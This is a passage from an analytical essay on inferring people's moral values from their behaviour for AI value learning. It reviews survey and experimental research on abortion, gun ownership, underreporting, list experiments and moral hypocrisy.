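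Both studies' samples are open to objection. Reardon and colleagues note that only 31 per cent of the women whom the Turnaway researchers invited completed an interview, and they argue that women who expected to feel bad about their abortions stayed away. That is a reasonable worry. They contrast this figure with the 91 per cent of women reporting an abortion who finished their own survey, but those women had already joined a panel that answers surveys for small rewards, whereas the Turnaway researchers asked clinic patients for five years of telephone interviews, a much larger request. Reardon's panel also somewhat under-represented Black, poorer and less educated women, and many of its members were recalling a decision from decades earlier.

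The two research programmes also questioned women at different times and in different formats. For *Understanding why women seek abortions in the US*, the Turnaway team asked women to give their reasons in their own words a week after the clinic visit. Reardon and Longbons (2023), in *Effects of Pressure to Abort on Women's Emotional Responses and Mental Health*, asked the panel to rate five kinds of pressure, including pressure from partners and money, and found that women who recalled more pressure also reported worse feelings. An open question may miss pressure that a woman is reluctant to mention. Reardon and colleagues acknowledge that a scale filled in 20 years later may pick up pressure that she perceives only in hindsight.

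Even so, both surveys give some support to the idea that, for some women, other considerations outweighed a value they still held. About 87 of the 226 women, or 38 per cent, said that the abortion was inconsistent with their values or preferences but also leaned towards calling it the right decision. A woman who thought her will had failed would be more likely to call the decision wrong. The finding that 60 per cent of all the women said they would have preferred to give birth if they had had more money or more support from others also fits this explanation, although nobody can check what they would have done.

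The 22 women who described their abortions as coerced should be considered separately. If a partner forced the decision, the abortion is evidence of his values and of her fear of him. A learner would be wrong to read it as a sign of her preference or her weakness.

### What group averages cannot show

Abortion patients' religion alone doesn't show a gap between their words and deeds, though people sometimes infer one from it. Many American patients belong to a church whose leaders condemn abortion, but members of a church disagree with each other and with their leaders. In Pew's surveys, most American Catholics say that abortion should be legal in all or most cases, while most white evangelical Protestants say that it should be illegal in all or most. A Catholic patient may well have the same views on the law as a patient with no religion.

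The same caution applies when a group's own opinions, and not just its leaders', conflict with what some members do. Suppose that 70 of the 100 women in a congregation believe abortion is always wrong, and that 25 of the 100 have had one. All 25 could be among the 30 women who don't hold the belief, in which case nobody has acted against her principles. Or all 25 could be among the 70 who do. If o is the share of a group who object to an act and a is the share who have done it, the share who have done what they object to lies between these limits:

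$$\max(0,\ o + a - 1) \ \le\ \text{share who did what they object to} \ \le\ \min(o,\ a)$$

For the congregation, the limits are 0 and 25 per cent. The lower limit is above zero only if the objectors and the women who have had abortions add up to more than the whole congregation, because then some women must be in both groups. This will seldom happen with abortion, because too few people have had one.

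The Turnaway researchers avoided the problem by asking each woman about her own beliefs. All of the women had sought an abortion, but those who had often attended religious services while growing up were more likely than the others to call abortion wrong.

### Helping with what one opposes

Far more people will be asked to help with an abortion than will have one, and being asked tests their principles in some of the same ways. Cowan and colleagues combined long interviews with the General Social Survey's questions about helping a close friend or relative get an abortion. About 1,500 of the adults surveyed were asked what help they would give if they were able. They were asked separately whether they were morally opposed to abortion, leaving the law aside.

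| Kind of help | All adults | Morally opposed adults |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 88% | 76% |
| Arrangements, such as a ride or childcare | 72% | 45% |
| Related costs, such as a hotel | Over half | About a third |
| Paying for the abortion itself | About a quarter | 6% |

The 76 and 6 per cent figures come from The Nation, a left-wing magazine, in its column on the study. Cowan and colleagues give both "over a third" and 30 per cent for related costs.

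People's moral view of abortion strongly predicted whether they would give practical help or money. Once the researchers knew this and people's other opinions on abortion, characteristics such as age, race, religion and income added little to the prediction. But after the researchers accounted for politics, background and other views on abortion, opponents were no less willing than anyone else to give emotional support. The pattern for money was the same in families earning $90,000 a year or more, so a lack of money alone does not explain the reluctance to pay.

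Paying for a friend's hotel but refusing to pay for her abortion makes little practical difference, since she can put the money she saves on the hotel toward the procedure. Cowan and colleagues call this refusal symbolic resistance. A learner that looked only at consequences would treat the two payments as equivalent and miss the evidence that some people care about keeping their distance from an act, whether or not they can prevent it.

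Some of the survey answers also contradicted each other when taken literally, even before any comparison with behaviour. Among people who said that abortion should be unavailable in at least one of six specific circumstances, such as when a woman is unmarried and doesn't want to marry the man, 20 per cent also said that it should be available for any reason. Some respondents may have misheard or lost patience, and others may have understood "any reason" as "any good reason".

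Cowan and colleagues used 217 interviews, conducted in 2019 in six regions of the United States, to learn how opponents justified helping. They studied the 74 people who said they were morally opposed to abortion in answer to the same survey question. Most were conservative, and most attended religious services weekly. The interviewers had not planned to ask about helping, but the subject often came up. People who had helped or would help explained it in three ways.

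Some people helped out of sympathy, which Cowan and colleagues call commiseration. Maxine, a conservative Republican, said that abortion is murder, but she had driven a friend from her addiction recovery group to a clinic. She was unwilling to condemn her friend because of what she knew about the friend's life. People who reasoned like this usually offered comfort and sometimes practical help, but rarely money.

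Others made an exception for someone close to them. Ryan, a liberal Democrat, thought a pregnant woman should accept the consequences of her choices. If his sister decided on an abortion after thinking it through, he would support her because he loved her, though he would not pay for it. He did not expect to do the same for a stranger.

Another group left the decision to the other person. Lydia, also a liberal Democrat, thought nobody should have an abortion except in cases such as rape or danger to health. When her son's partner became pregnant, Lydia offered to pay for an abortion, help with an adoption or help raise the baby, whichever the partner wanted. People in this group offered the widest range of help.

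For a learner, these explanations imply different reward functions. Maxine's opposition to abortion competes with her compassion for people in trouble, and Ryan's competes with his loyalty to his sister. Lydia puts great weight on letting another adult decide. If her rule is mainly about what she herself should do, helping someone else doesn't break it, and the learner has mistaken a narrow principle for a broad one.

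However, the reasons people give for helping may not be what causes them to help. Cowan and colleagues note that people often decide by intuition and construct a justification afterwards. Many of their examples are also hypothetical, and they reported only on the opponents who were willing to help. The interviews show how these opponents make sense of helping. A learner would need to see them help or refuse in varied situations to find out whether their stated reasons determine what they do.

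### Whether they believe that abortion is murder

Cowan and colleagues deny that these helpers are hypocrites. The columnist in The Nation mostly agrees, but she doubts that people who call abortion murder believe it. She argues that if your niece planned to kill her newborn, you would not offer her a lift or tell yourself that it was her decision.

The argument compares two choices that differ mainly in the victim. Suppose Maxine's loyalty to her friend is worth 5 points. If she helps with an abortion but would refuse to help kill a newborn, her objection to helping must be worth less than 5 points in the first case and more than 5 in the second. So she does not treat the two acts as equally bad, whatever she calls them.

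That conclusion holds only if the two situations are alike in every other way, and they aren't. Maxine could prevent the killing of a newborn by calling the police. If she refuses to drive her friend to a legal clinic, the friend will probably find another lift, so her refusal would end the friendship and perhaps save nobody. She may also think that a frightened pregnant woman is less to blame than a parent who kills a child. So she can object less to helping with an abortion even if she regards the two deaths as equally terrible.

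Willingness to help also falls as the help comes closer to the procedure, from 76 per cent for comfort to 6 per cent for payment. People who only professed to oppose abortion would have less reason to make these distinctions. The figures are good evidence that most opponents do object to abortion. They are weaker evidence that everyone who calls it "murder" means the word literally, and the survey didn't ask about that word.

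### Motives behind policy views

People can also sincerely hold a principle but be wrong about how much of their position it explains. In a Pew survey, 93 per cent of Americans who oppose abortion in all cases said their views were very or extremely well described by the statement that life begins at conception and that a fetus is a person with rights. Moon and Krems (2025), in *Pro-Life Policy Preferences Partly Reflect Desires to Suppress Casual Sexual Behavior*, tested whether concern for life could account for the policies such people support.

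They reasoned that someone who opposes abortion purely to save lives should support any law that prevents it, if the laws prevent equally many abortions at the same cost. Someone who also wants to discourage casual sex should prefer laws that make it costlier. In their first experiment, 1,004 Americans, including a deliberately large number of Republicans, rated how far they agreed that abortion is a type of murder and that it violates an unborn person's right to life. Each participant then read one of four bills at random:

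- a ban with fines and possible jail for women and doctors
- sex education that taught abstinence outside marriage
- comprehensive sex education with access to birth control
- a programme of essential care for newborns who would otherwise die

Each bill would supposedly cost $57 billion and save about 634,000 fetal or newborn lives over ten years.

People who opposed abortion more strongly were more supportive of the ban (a slope of 1.72) and of abstinence education (0.70), but less supportive of comprehensive sex education (−0.38). Opposition to abortion had no clear relation to support for the newborn programme. Among the 263 people with the highest possible opposition score, support for comprehensive sex education was 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than support for each of the other bills.

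In the second experiment, 554 people each rated the ban, abstinence education and comprehensive sex education, and the pattern was the same, with slopes of 1.61, 1.26 and −0.46. The 54 strongest opponents rated comprehensive sex education 1.81 points below the ban and 1.24 points below abstinence education, on a scale from 1 to 7. The results held in both experiments when the researchers controlled for religiosity and conservatism.

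One weakness is that participants may not have believed the figures. An opponent of abortion who thinks that comprehensive sex education doesn't work has a simple reason to rate it lower. When Moon and Krems controlled for how effective people thought each bill would be, the difference from the ban shrank to 0.76 points and the difference from abstinence education to 0.62, which just missed statistical significance. They reply that people may doubt the bill's effectiveness because they dislike it. That is possible, but it makes their theory consistent with the difference either disappearing or remaining, so this check gives the theory little support.

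A more basic difficulty is that a person can openly hold two values. Someone who believes both that abortion kills and that sex belongs in marriage will like abstinence education for both reasons and be torn over a bill that provides contraceptives. This pattern requires no hidden motive, and controlling for general religiosity would only partly remove it. Moon and Krems measured people's own interest in casual sex but not their desire to discourage it in others, which they acknowledge is different. The strongest opponents of abortion also gave comprehensive sex education moderate support on average, above the midpoint of the scale in the first experiment and near it in the second.

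Moon and Krems expect to find self-interested moral reasoning on all sides, and they do not accuse anyone of lying. They point out that supporters of abortion rights who appeal to bodily autonomy may also support seat-belt laws or laws against drinking during pregnancy. They offer this only as an example and leave it to future work to test whether pro-choice views reflect an impartial concern for autonomy. A comparable experiment could offer supporters of abortion rights several bills that each protect the same number of people's control over their bodies, including some for causes that conservatives favour. Researchers could also offer gun-control supporters several ways of saving the same number of lives, only some of which restrict guns, and offer gun-rights supporters several equally effective means of self-defence.

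Until someone runs such experiments, a designer who discounted pro-life reasons because of Moon and Krems's results, but took pro-choice reasons at face value, would be treating the two sides differently because psychologists happened to study one of them. Moon and Krems also compared survey answers only with other survey answers, so their results bear on how a learner should interpret a stated reason or a vote, but are little evidence of what Dana would do if she were pregnant.

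### Gun owners who want stricter laws

People's views on gun laws can seem to conflict with whether they own a gun, in either political direction. Pew's polls have found many people who own a gun and want stricter laws, and many who own none and oppose them. Most gun owners favour background checks on private sales, for example. People without guns are more likely to support most restrictions, but a substantial minority of them do not.

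Both combinations can be consistent. A gun owner who passed a background check can want everyone else to pass one too. Someone who owns no gun and opposes restrictions may value a right she doesn't use, just as people who never protest may value the freedom to do so. Like a Turnaway patient who called abortion wrong but wanted it legal, she separates what she would choose from what the law should allow.

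The neighbour belongs to a much smaller group, because she owns a handgun and thinks that private citizens should not. A pollster who asked owners only whether gun laws should be stricter would group her with owners who want background checks, and would greatly overestimate how many people are like her. The pollster could find her only by asking handgun owners whether it is wrong to keep a handgun, as the Turnaway interviewers asked women who had sought abortions whether abortion is wrong. The opposite case is a man who says that every responsible adult ought to keep a gun to protect their family, but has never bought one. His failure to act is easier to overlook than her purchase, and a learner that records only purchases will never detect it.

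### People who never face the choice

Clinic studies include only women who sought an abortion, so they can show how many patients object to abortion but not how many objectors would have one. The two shares can be very different. A rough calculation is possible with Bayes' rule, which converts one into the other:

$$P(\text{abortion} \mid \text{objects}) = \frac{P(\text{objects} \mid \text{abortion}) \times P(\text{abortion})}{P(\text{objects})}$$

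In the Turnaway Study, 20 per cent of patients called abortion wrong. Cowan and colleagues report that about a quarter of American women will have had an abortion by the age of 45 if current rates persist, and Woodruff and colleagues cite a 2016 poll in which about 47 per cent of Americans called abortion morally wrong. Together, these figures imply that about 11 per cent of women who call abortion wrong will have had one by 45 (0.20 × 0.25 / 0.47), compared with about 38 per cent of other women. The estimate is crude, because the poll included men, the patients gave their views after the event, and the figures depend on people reporting abortions and opinions honestly. Still, it suggests that women who object to abortion are much less likely to have one, which a learner could not tell from the patients alone.

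Even the 11 per cent doesn't show how often people act against the principle when it is tested, because most objectors never have an unwanted pregnancy. Some avoid sex or use contraception, and others are lucky or infertile. If half of the women who object had faced the decision, about 21 per cent of those would have chosen abortion, and if only a quarter had faced it, about 42 per cent would have. Survey researchers would have to ask objectors about unwanted pregnancies they continued, as well as those they ended, to find out which figure is closer.

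A learner trained on behaviour therefore has no direct evidence about most people's values on abortion. Its data may include thousands of choices by a woman who has never been pregnant, but none of them shows what she would do in Dana's position. Men never face the choice as patients, and they appear in the data only if they help with, pay for or obstruct someone else's abortion. If the learner assumes that everyone would choose as patients did, it will use a few women's difficult decisions to infer the values of people who have never had to make one.

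Gun purchases leave out fewer people, because most American adults could buy a gun and can reconsider every year. But not buying one is weak evidence of a person's moral values. Someone without a handgun may believe that private citizens shouldn't have them, may be unable to afford one, or may never have thought about it. A learner that has only sales records cannot distinguish these people.

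## How much people misreport on abortion and guns

Sales and clinic records are so incomplete that researchers usually have to ask people whether they own a gun or have had an abortion. Some people hide it because they expect disapproval. Researchers can detect this by comparing the answers with a count from another source, asking again more privately, or using a question format that conceals each person's answer.

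### Checking surveys against a count of abortions

*Abortion Reporting in the United States* (Lindberg, Kost and colleagues, 2020) compares three national surveys with a census of abortion providers. The researchers work at the Guttmacher Institute, which supports abortion rights and runs the census. They weighted each survey to represent the population it covered, then divided the number of abortions women reported by the number estimated from the census for similar women over the same years. They did the same for births, using official birth records.

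| Survey | How women answered | Share of abortions reported (95% interval) | Share of births reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Survey of Family Growth | To an interviewer, face to face | 40% (36–44) | 107% |
| National Survey of Family Growth | Privately, on a computer | 72% (65–80) | Not compared |
| National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1997 | Privately, on a computer | 30% (24–35) | 86% |
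| Add Health, a study of former school pupils | Privately, on a computer | 31% (25–37) | 71% |

The birth figures help to rule out missing women as the main explanation for the shortfall. The youth survey, for example, had no recent immigrants. When the researchers excluded all foreign-born women from both sides of the comparison, the share of births reported rose to 108 per cent, but the share of abortions reported rose only to 33 per cent. Forgetting doesn't seem to explain the shortfall either, because women reported about 40 per cent of their abortions to interviewers whether the period was three, five or eight years. The census misses an estimated 4 per cent of abortions, so the true reporting rates are probably slightly lower.

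In the National Survey of Family Growth, each woman first spoke to an interviewer and then answered again on a computer, hearing the questions through earphones. The total number of abortions reported on the computer was nearly twice as high. Lindberg and Scott (2018), in *Effect of ACASI on Reporting of Abortion and Other Pregnancy Outcomes*, found that 46 per cent more women reported an abortion on the computer than to the interviewer in 2011–2015. The computer question covered only the previous five years, however, and some women seem to have included older abortions. Allowing six years for the interview answers reduced the difference to 36 per cent. In 2002, when both questions covered a woman's whole life, the difference was 14 per cent for abortions and close to zero for births. Women do seem to report more abortions when they have more privacy, but the increase is smaller than the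 near-doubling suggests.

Having women answer on a computer is also not enough by itself, since the other two surveys did this and recorded less than a third of abortions. Lindberg and colleagues suggest that the National Survey of Family Growth did better because its computer section gave women a second chance to answer, began by acknowledging that women are sometimes reluctant to mention a pregnancy, and asked about abortion in a single question.

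The British evidence also favours a simple question. *Comparing reporting of abortions in three nationally-representative surveys* (Scott, Bajos and colleagues) estimates that women reported 86 per cent of abortions in a British survey in 2000, which asked directly whether they had ever had one. In 2010 the same survey series asked for a history of every pregnancy, and the figure was 72 per cent. A French telephone survey that also asked for a history recorded 66 per cent. The samples included few abortions, and the margins of error for the two British figures overlap, so the decline may be partly chance. If it is real, some women may be leaving out pregnancies to finish sooner. In the American interviews, each abortion a woman mentioned led to at least six more questions. A value learner that treated every omission as a sign of shame would misread women who only wanted to shorten the interview.

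### Whether stigma in a state predicts silence

If women conceal abortions because people around them disapprove, they might conceal more of them in states where disapproval is common. *State-Level Variation in Abortion Stigma and Women and Men's Abortion Underreporting* (Maddow-Zimet, Lindberg and Castle, 2021) tested this with the National Survey of Family Growth, grouping states by abortion laws, abortion rate, number of clinics, public opinion and the importance of religion. Across the groups, women told interviewers about only 35 to 48 per cent of abortions, and no difference between groups was statistically significant.

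The researchers also compared each person's two answers. Of those who disclosed an abortion on the computer (for men, of a pregnancy they had fathered), 41 per cent of women and 39 per cent of men had told the interviewer about fewer abortions or none. Among women, the share was 53 per cent in the states with the fewest clinics, compared with 36 and 39 per cent in the other two groups of states. It was also higher where fewer people supported legal abortion. Abortion laws, the abortion rate and religion made no clear difference for women, and none of the five measures did for men. With so many comparisons, one or two differences could have arisen by chance.

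These results do not rule out an effect of stigma. A woman may care more about what her mother or people at her church think than about opinion across her state, and comparing two answers misses anyone who concealed an abortion both times. But a designer could not use the politics of Dana's state to estimate how likely she is to disclose her abortion.

Differences between groups of women were larger. Lindberg and colleagues found that Catholic women reported 29 per cent of their abortions to interviewers, while women with no religion reported 47 per cent. Women with household incomes at least twice the poverty line reported 55 per cent, and those below the line reported 32 per cent. When women answered on a computer, these differences were no longer statistically significant, though the estimates were also less precise.

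### List experiments

A list experiment lets people disclose something without the researcher knowing who disclosed it. Here is an invented example. Researchers divide 1,000 women at random into two groups of 500. Women in one group see four ordinary items, such as having broken a bone or taken a prescription drug, and state how many apply to them without saying which. Women in the other group see the same four items plus "had an abortion". The average count is 2.15 in the first group and 2.40 in the second. Since the groups should otherwise be alike, the extra item accounts for the difference:

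$$\hat{\pi} = \bar{Y}_{\text{with}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{without}} = 2.40 - 2.15 = 0.25$$

An estimated 25 per cent of the women have had an abortion. If only 12 per cent say yes when the researchers ask directly, about half of those who have had one deny it. Of every 88 women who say no, 13 (about 15 per cent) are concealing an abortion. The method doesn't identify them, so a learner could become less certain about every denial but could not tell whether Dana's was false.

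This privacy makes the estimate less precise, because the ordinary items add variation. If the women's counts have a standard deviation of 0.8, the 95 per cent margin of error on the 25 per cent estimate is about 10 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for the direct answer. Halving the list estimate's margin would take four times as many women. Many researchers therefore use a double list experiment, in which they show every woman two lists, only one of which includes abortion, and average the two estimates.

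The method also depends on women answering honestly and counting the ordinary items the same way whether or not abortion is on the list. If all five items applied to a woman, answering "five" would reveal her abortion, so researchers usually include an ordinary item that applies to few women.

Real list experiments on abortion have had mixed results. The Ohio figures below come from *Comparison of abortion incidence estimates derived from direct survey questions* (Hood, Moseson and colleagues, 2022). *Can a List Experiment Improve Validity of Abortion Measurement?* (Bell and Bishai, 2019) reports the Indian figures and summarises the Liberian study and the American online pilot. The Senegalese and Malawian estimates come from *Reducing underreporting of abortion in surveys*.

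| Where | List estimate | Direct question |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 32% | About a fifth as high, in a survey six years earlier |
| United States, online pilot | 22% | 18% (difference not statistically significant) |
| Ohio | 8.5% | 8.4% and 8.0%, with two wordings |
| Rajasthan, India | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Senegal | 2.8%, past five years (interval 0–10.4%) | 0.4%, lifetime |
| Malawi | 0.9% (interval 0–7.6%) | Not asked |

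In Ohio, 2,529 women took part without an interviewer present. They may have answered the direct questions honestly because the survey was private, or they may have concealed abortions in both formats. Among women aged 40 to 44, the list estimate was 23 per cent, well above the 13 to 15 per cent who disclosed an abortion directly and close to the national estimate of about a quarter. This is not reliable evidence that the lists produced more honest answers, because the age groups were too small for the method. The same lists gave an impossible estimate of minus 11 per cent for women aged 18 to 24. The lists did have a practical advantage, since 2 to 4 per cent of women left them unanswered, compared with 13 per cent for one of the direct questions.

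The failure in Rajasthan is more worrying, because the sample of 6,035 women was larger and Bell and Bishai could check some of the answers. Among women who admitted an abortion when an interviewer asked directly, the list estimate should have been near 100 per cent, but it was 68 per cent, so about a third of the abortions these women were willing to disclose were missing from their counts. Among women who denied having an abortion, adding abortion to the list lowered the average count, which should be impossible if they counted the other items as usual. Some may have misunderstood the task, and others may have given a low number to avoid being associated with the sensitive item.

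### A vote people did not want to admit

Researchers have used list experiments to measure opinions for longer than they have used them to measure abortions. One American election study gave people a list of items, including a Black person becoming president, and asked how many they disliked. Usually nobody knows the true share of people who hold an opinion, but an election provides an official count of votes.

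*An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, 2016) compared survey estimates of the vote in a 2011 Mississippi referendum on an anti-abortion measure with the official result. The researchers asked people about their vote both directly and with three indirect methods. Direct questions substantially understated the vote against the measure. A list experiment came closer to the official result, and randomised response and an endorsement experiment came closer still. In randomised response, a private chance device determines whether a person answers truthfully or gives a fixed reply. In an endorsement experiment, researchers infer people's views from how they rate something linked to the contested position. The endorsement experiment also had the widest margins of error.

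In Mississippi, then, people concealed the answer more favourable to abortion rights. A learner that took these voters' direct answers at face value would have judged them more opposed to abortion than their votes indicated. But the comparison gives only a group total, so it does not show which people misreported their vote.

### Guns that owners do not mention

The United States has no national register of gun owners, so researchers cannot check survey answers about guns the way they check answers about abortions. *Prevalence of Firearm Ownership Among Individuals With Major Depressive Symptoms* used two substitutes. The first was a set of state estimates by RAND, a research organisation, which combine polls with suicide rates, permits and background checks. If owners conceal guns from pollsters, these estimates will reflect some of that concealment. The second was the number of federal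 background checks, which omits some sales and does not show how many people bought the guns.

Researchers can at least count the people who won't answer. In *Assessment of Latent Subgroups With Suicidal Ideation and Suicidal Behavior*, 13.2 per cent of 10,625 American respondents declined or skipped the question on gun ownership. Of those who answered yes or no, 30 per cent owned a gun. Even if everyone who answered told the truth, the share of owners in the full sample could be anywhere from 26 to 40 per cent, depending on how many of the people who avoided the question or were unsure owned a gun. In *Experiences of violence in daily life among adults in California*, only 0.8 per cent left the ownership question unanswered. The surveys differed in many ways, so the reason for the gap is unclear, but a designer should not assume that one refusal rate applies everywhere.

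People who skip a survey question about gun ownership are not obviously concealing guns. *Nonresponse to an item assessing firearm ownership* found that they tended to be younger than those who answered, and were more likely to be women and less likely to be white, whereas gun owners are more often white men. But the people who skipped the question resembled owners in having higher rates of probable depression and suicidal thoughts, and they could easily include women who own handguns and would rather not discuss them.

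Some gun owners probably deny having a gun. In the study *Evaluation of a mobile safety center's impact on pediatric home safety knowledge*, staff offered families gun locks without asking whether they had guns. Several participants later denied having a firearm at home but reported using the lock. They may have been uncomfortable admitting they had a gun, or they may have ticked the wrong box. We can't tell how common false denials are from a few contradictory answers or from the refusal rates. A designer therefore has only a range of possible reporting rates for guns, whereas the rate for abortions has been measured.

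### When a record of deeds is really a record of statements

Survey answers about abortions, guns and votes are statements to an interviewer, so a designer who labels them "behaviour" and uses them to test what people profess is only comparing statements with other statements. If Dana says that abortion is wrong and that she has never had one, the learner will find no conflict between her stated values and her reported behaviour. But the same wish for approval may have shaped both answers, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is true.

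Underreporting can distort how closely a population's conduct appears to follow its principles. The earlier rough estimate was that 11 per cent of women who call abortion wrong will have had one by 45, compared with 38 per cent of other women. Suppose the objectors disclose abortions at the rate Catholic women did in the interviews, 29 per cent, and the others at the rate of women with no religion, 47 per cent. A survey would then record abortions for about 3 per cent of objectors and 18 per cent of the rest. The true rates differ by a factor of 3.5 but the recorded rates by a factor of 5.6, so the learner would overestimate how strictly principles govern conduct. Catholic women are an imperfect stand-in for objectors, since many of them do not object to abortion.

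If objectors were the more candid group, the error would be in the opposite direction. Lindberg and colleagues simulated surveys and found that even modest differences in concealment between groups could greatly exaggerate or hide a real relation. They also warn that a woman who leaves out an abortion may change related answers to match, for instance by overstating how consistently she used contraception. In that case, a learner could not fully correct her record by adding the missing abortion.

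How researchers recruit people therefore matters. The Turnaway Study recruited at clinics, so it did not depend on women to disclose an abortion, though they could still slightly misreport their moral views on the telephone. Reardon's online survey could include only women willing to report an abortion, and those who conceal one may feel differently about it. Clinic and sales records do not depend on what people are willing to say, but collecting them for a learner would invade privacy much more than a survey does.

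### Why one correction will not fit every community

A designer can't correct for underreported abortions with a single multiplier, because the share that women report varies between groups and surveys. If women tell interviewers about 40 per cent of their abortions, multiplying by 2.5 gives the right national total, but the multiplier would need to be about 3.4 for Catholic women and 2.1 for women with no religion. For the British survey of 2000 it would be about 1.2, so a designer who used 2.5 there would estimate more than twice the true number of abortions.

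The effect of privacy also varies between groups and over time. Lindberg and Scott found that in 2011–2015 more than twice as many married women reported an abortion on the computer as to the interviewer, while among women who had never married the increase was 33 per cent. The increase was 69 per cent for women who attended religious services at least monthly and 32 per cent for those who attended less often. The computer question was the same in 2006–2010, but the overall increase was 32 per cent then and 46 per cent in 2011–2015, so a correction based on the earlier data would have been too small for the later survey.

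Whether women report an abortion may also depend on who asks and on the social and political climate. Scott and colleagues cite American research in which women were less likely to report an abortion to an interviewer of a different race. They also cite a 1993 survey in Romania, where abortion was common and had strong political support. Women in that survey reported about 80 per cent of abortions.

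For opinions, even the direction of the correction can change between communities. Adjusting answers towards the pro-choice side would have improved the direct estimates in Mississippi, but it might make estimates worse on a campus where people are embarrassed to say they oppose abortion. Dana's neighbour might hide her handgun from colleagues who favour gun control, while a man in a hunting town might hide that he wants handguns banned. The campus and handgun examples are conjectures, and a designer would have to test each community separately. Recording who asked each question, how they asked it and who could overhear would help a learner compare one person's answers to different audiences.

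Researchers who study abortion usually assume that the higher of two estimates is closer to the truth, because few women would invent an abortion. If Dana tells an interviewer that she has had no abortions but reports one on a computer, the learner has good reason to believe the computer answer, unless she misread the question. The learner can't apply the same rule to her moral view, because a higher figure for opposition to abortion could mean that people are answering candidly in one community but saying what their neighbours expect in another.

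## Experiments comparing professed principles with real choices

Experimenters can't randomly assign women to have an abortion or continue a pregnancy, so they have studied the gap between principle and conduct in smaller moral choices, such as who gets a boring task, who receives an electric shock, and whether to buy eggs from caged hens. They can watch the choice or work out what honest behaviour would look like across a group, so they don't have to rely on people's accounts of what they did.

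### Wanting to be fair and wanting to look fair

For *In a Very Different Voice* (1997), Batson and colleagues asked 80 female undergraduates, across three studies, to divide two tasks, one rewarding and one dull, between themselves and another participant. When nobody mentioned morality, 16 of 20 women took the rewarding task. In a later study, 20 participants could flip a coin to decide. Ten flipped it and ten chose not to, and in each group nine ended up with the rewarding task.

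The coin separates motives that otherwise produce the same result. Someone who wants to be fair flips it and accepts the outcome. Someone who cares only about getting the better task has no reason to flip it. Someone who wants to look fair flips it but accepts the outcome only if she wins. If all ten flippers had been honest, the chance of nine or more winning would have been about 1 per cent (11/1,024). About five should have lost, so roughly four of those five seem to have ignored the coin. As with a list experiment, this estimates how many people cheated but doesn't identify them.

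People who took the better task after flipping a coin rated their conduct as more moral than those who took it without flipping. Some of the flippers had won honestly, and their ratings might have raised the average. Batson, Thompson and Chen tested this explanation in *Moral hypocrisy: addressing some alternatives* (2002) and found no support for it, or for the idea that people falsified the result because social standards were not on their minds.

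Another possibility is that people misread the coin in their own favour, for example by deciding afterwards that heads had meant "I win". *Moral Hypocrisy: Appearing Moral to Oneself Without Being So* (1999) describes a version in which labels on the coin prevented this, but the results were still unfair. When participants sat facing a mirror, however, those who flipped took the better task exactly half the time. The mirror was meant to make people compare their conduct with their standards.

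The mirror had this effect only if people had moral standards in mind before they acted. Otherwise it made them adjust their standards to fit their behaviour, and they acted less morally. A learner that collects people's stated principles after they have acted may therefore record ones they revised to suit the act. The Turnaway researchers suspected something similar when women's views on abortion differed depending on whether they had obtained one.

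In *Moral masquerades*, a later review of these experiments, Batson concludes that he and his colleagues found considerable evidence of hypocrisy and little evidence that people wanted to be moral for its own sake. The coin flips alone do not justify such a strong conclusion, because weak will could produce the same pattern. A participant might flip the coin in good faith, lose, and then find that she can't face the dull task.

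Offering people a coin flip that they can't fudge helps to distinguish hypocrisy from weak willpower. A person who sincerely wants to be fair but doubts her willpower should welcome the coin because it protects her from temptation, while a hypocrite should avoid it. *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* reports three studies with 256 participants, based on the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with another who has no say. People were willing to let an apparently fair coin decide the payoffs only if they could fudge the result, as the hypocrisy explanation predicts.

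The same studies found hypocrisy within individuals, who said one thing and did another, and between groups, who behaved differently when their choices affected payoffs. Hypocrisy was more common among people who valued conformity. The researchers concluded that hypocrites are managing other people's impressions of them, not deceiving themselves. If so, a sufficiently private question should elicit an honest answer. But the 1999 experiments suggest that hypocrites avoid comparing their conduct with their standards, in which case even a diary could mislead a learner.

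These experiments replicate the basic pattern well, but the early samples were small and participants had little to lose. We can't infer what a student would do about a pregnancy from her cheating a stranger out of a more enjoyable half-hour. Almost nobody disputes the rule of fairness that Batson's participants broke, whereas many people dispute Dana's rule.

### Paying to prevent pain

*What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) compared imagined and real choices between money and another person's pain. Each participant in the real version received £20 and could spend up to £1 on each of 20 trials to weaken or stop an electric shock to someone they had just met. At the end, they could multiply the money they had kept by a random number from 1 to 10. The other person was working with the researchers, and participants watched recordings of earlier shocks that they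 believed were live.

The 20 people who made the real choice kept £12.52 on average. Another 26 people read a short description of the choice and said they would keep £1.53 on average. Everyone who made the real choice kept some money, but only 7 per cent of the others said they would. In a separate group of 88 people who had predicted the results, 74 per cent expected real participants to be less willing to inflict harm than people who only imagined the choice.

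The difference is partly due to the question's format. In the written version, people said whether they would spend the £20 to stop all the shocks or keep it. They kept £1.53 on average, with a standard deviation of £5.43, which fits two people keeping the full £20 and the other 24 keeping nothing. People in the real version could compromise, and they spent £7.48 on average. If all the multipliers were equally likely, this cost them about £41 in expected winnings. They still cared about the other person's pain, though less than the written answers suggested.

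FeldmanHall and colleagues then made the imagined choice more realistic in stages. One group read a longer description. Another group worked through all 20 trials on a computer. A third group of 15 people also met the other person and felt a sample shock, so that only the money and the shocks they chose were imaginary. People kept more money at each stage, and in the most realistic version the amount did not differ significantly from what people kept when the choice was real. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a difference of about £3.

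This result counts against two explanations of the original gap. If people had answered the written question generously just to look good, they should also have been generous with imaginary money in the realistic version, since it cost them nothing. If real cash had weakened their will, they should have kept less when there was no cash. A better explanation is that the short question didn't bring to mind what people would weigh when choosing, so they reported a value they held but misjudged how much other considerations would count against it.

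Disbelief might also explain why people kept the real money, since a fake shock harms nobody. FeldmanHall and colleagues excluded four people who expressed serious doubts. The 15 who were most convinced kept £11.75 on average, close to the overall figure. Another weakness is that different people took part in the real and imagined versions, so the experiment shows that the two groups differed, but not that any individual acted differently from how she said she would.

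### Shocking one mouse to spare five

In FeldmanHall's experiment, people could profit by letting someone else suffer. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) describes an experiment without that profit, adapted from the trolley problem, in which a person can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one bystander instead of five. In the laboratory, 192 students each had 20 seconds to decide whether to let a painful shock reach a cage of five mice or press a button to redirect it to a cage with one. No mouse received a shock. Another 83 students from the same population answered a written version.

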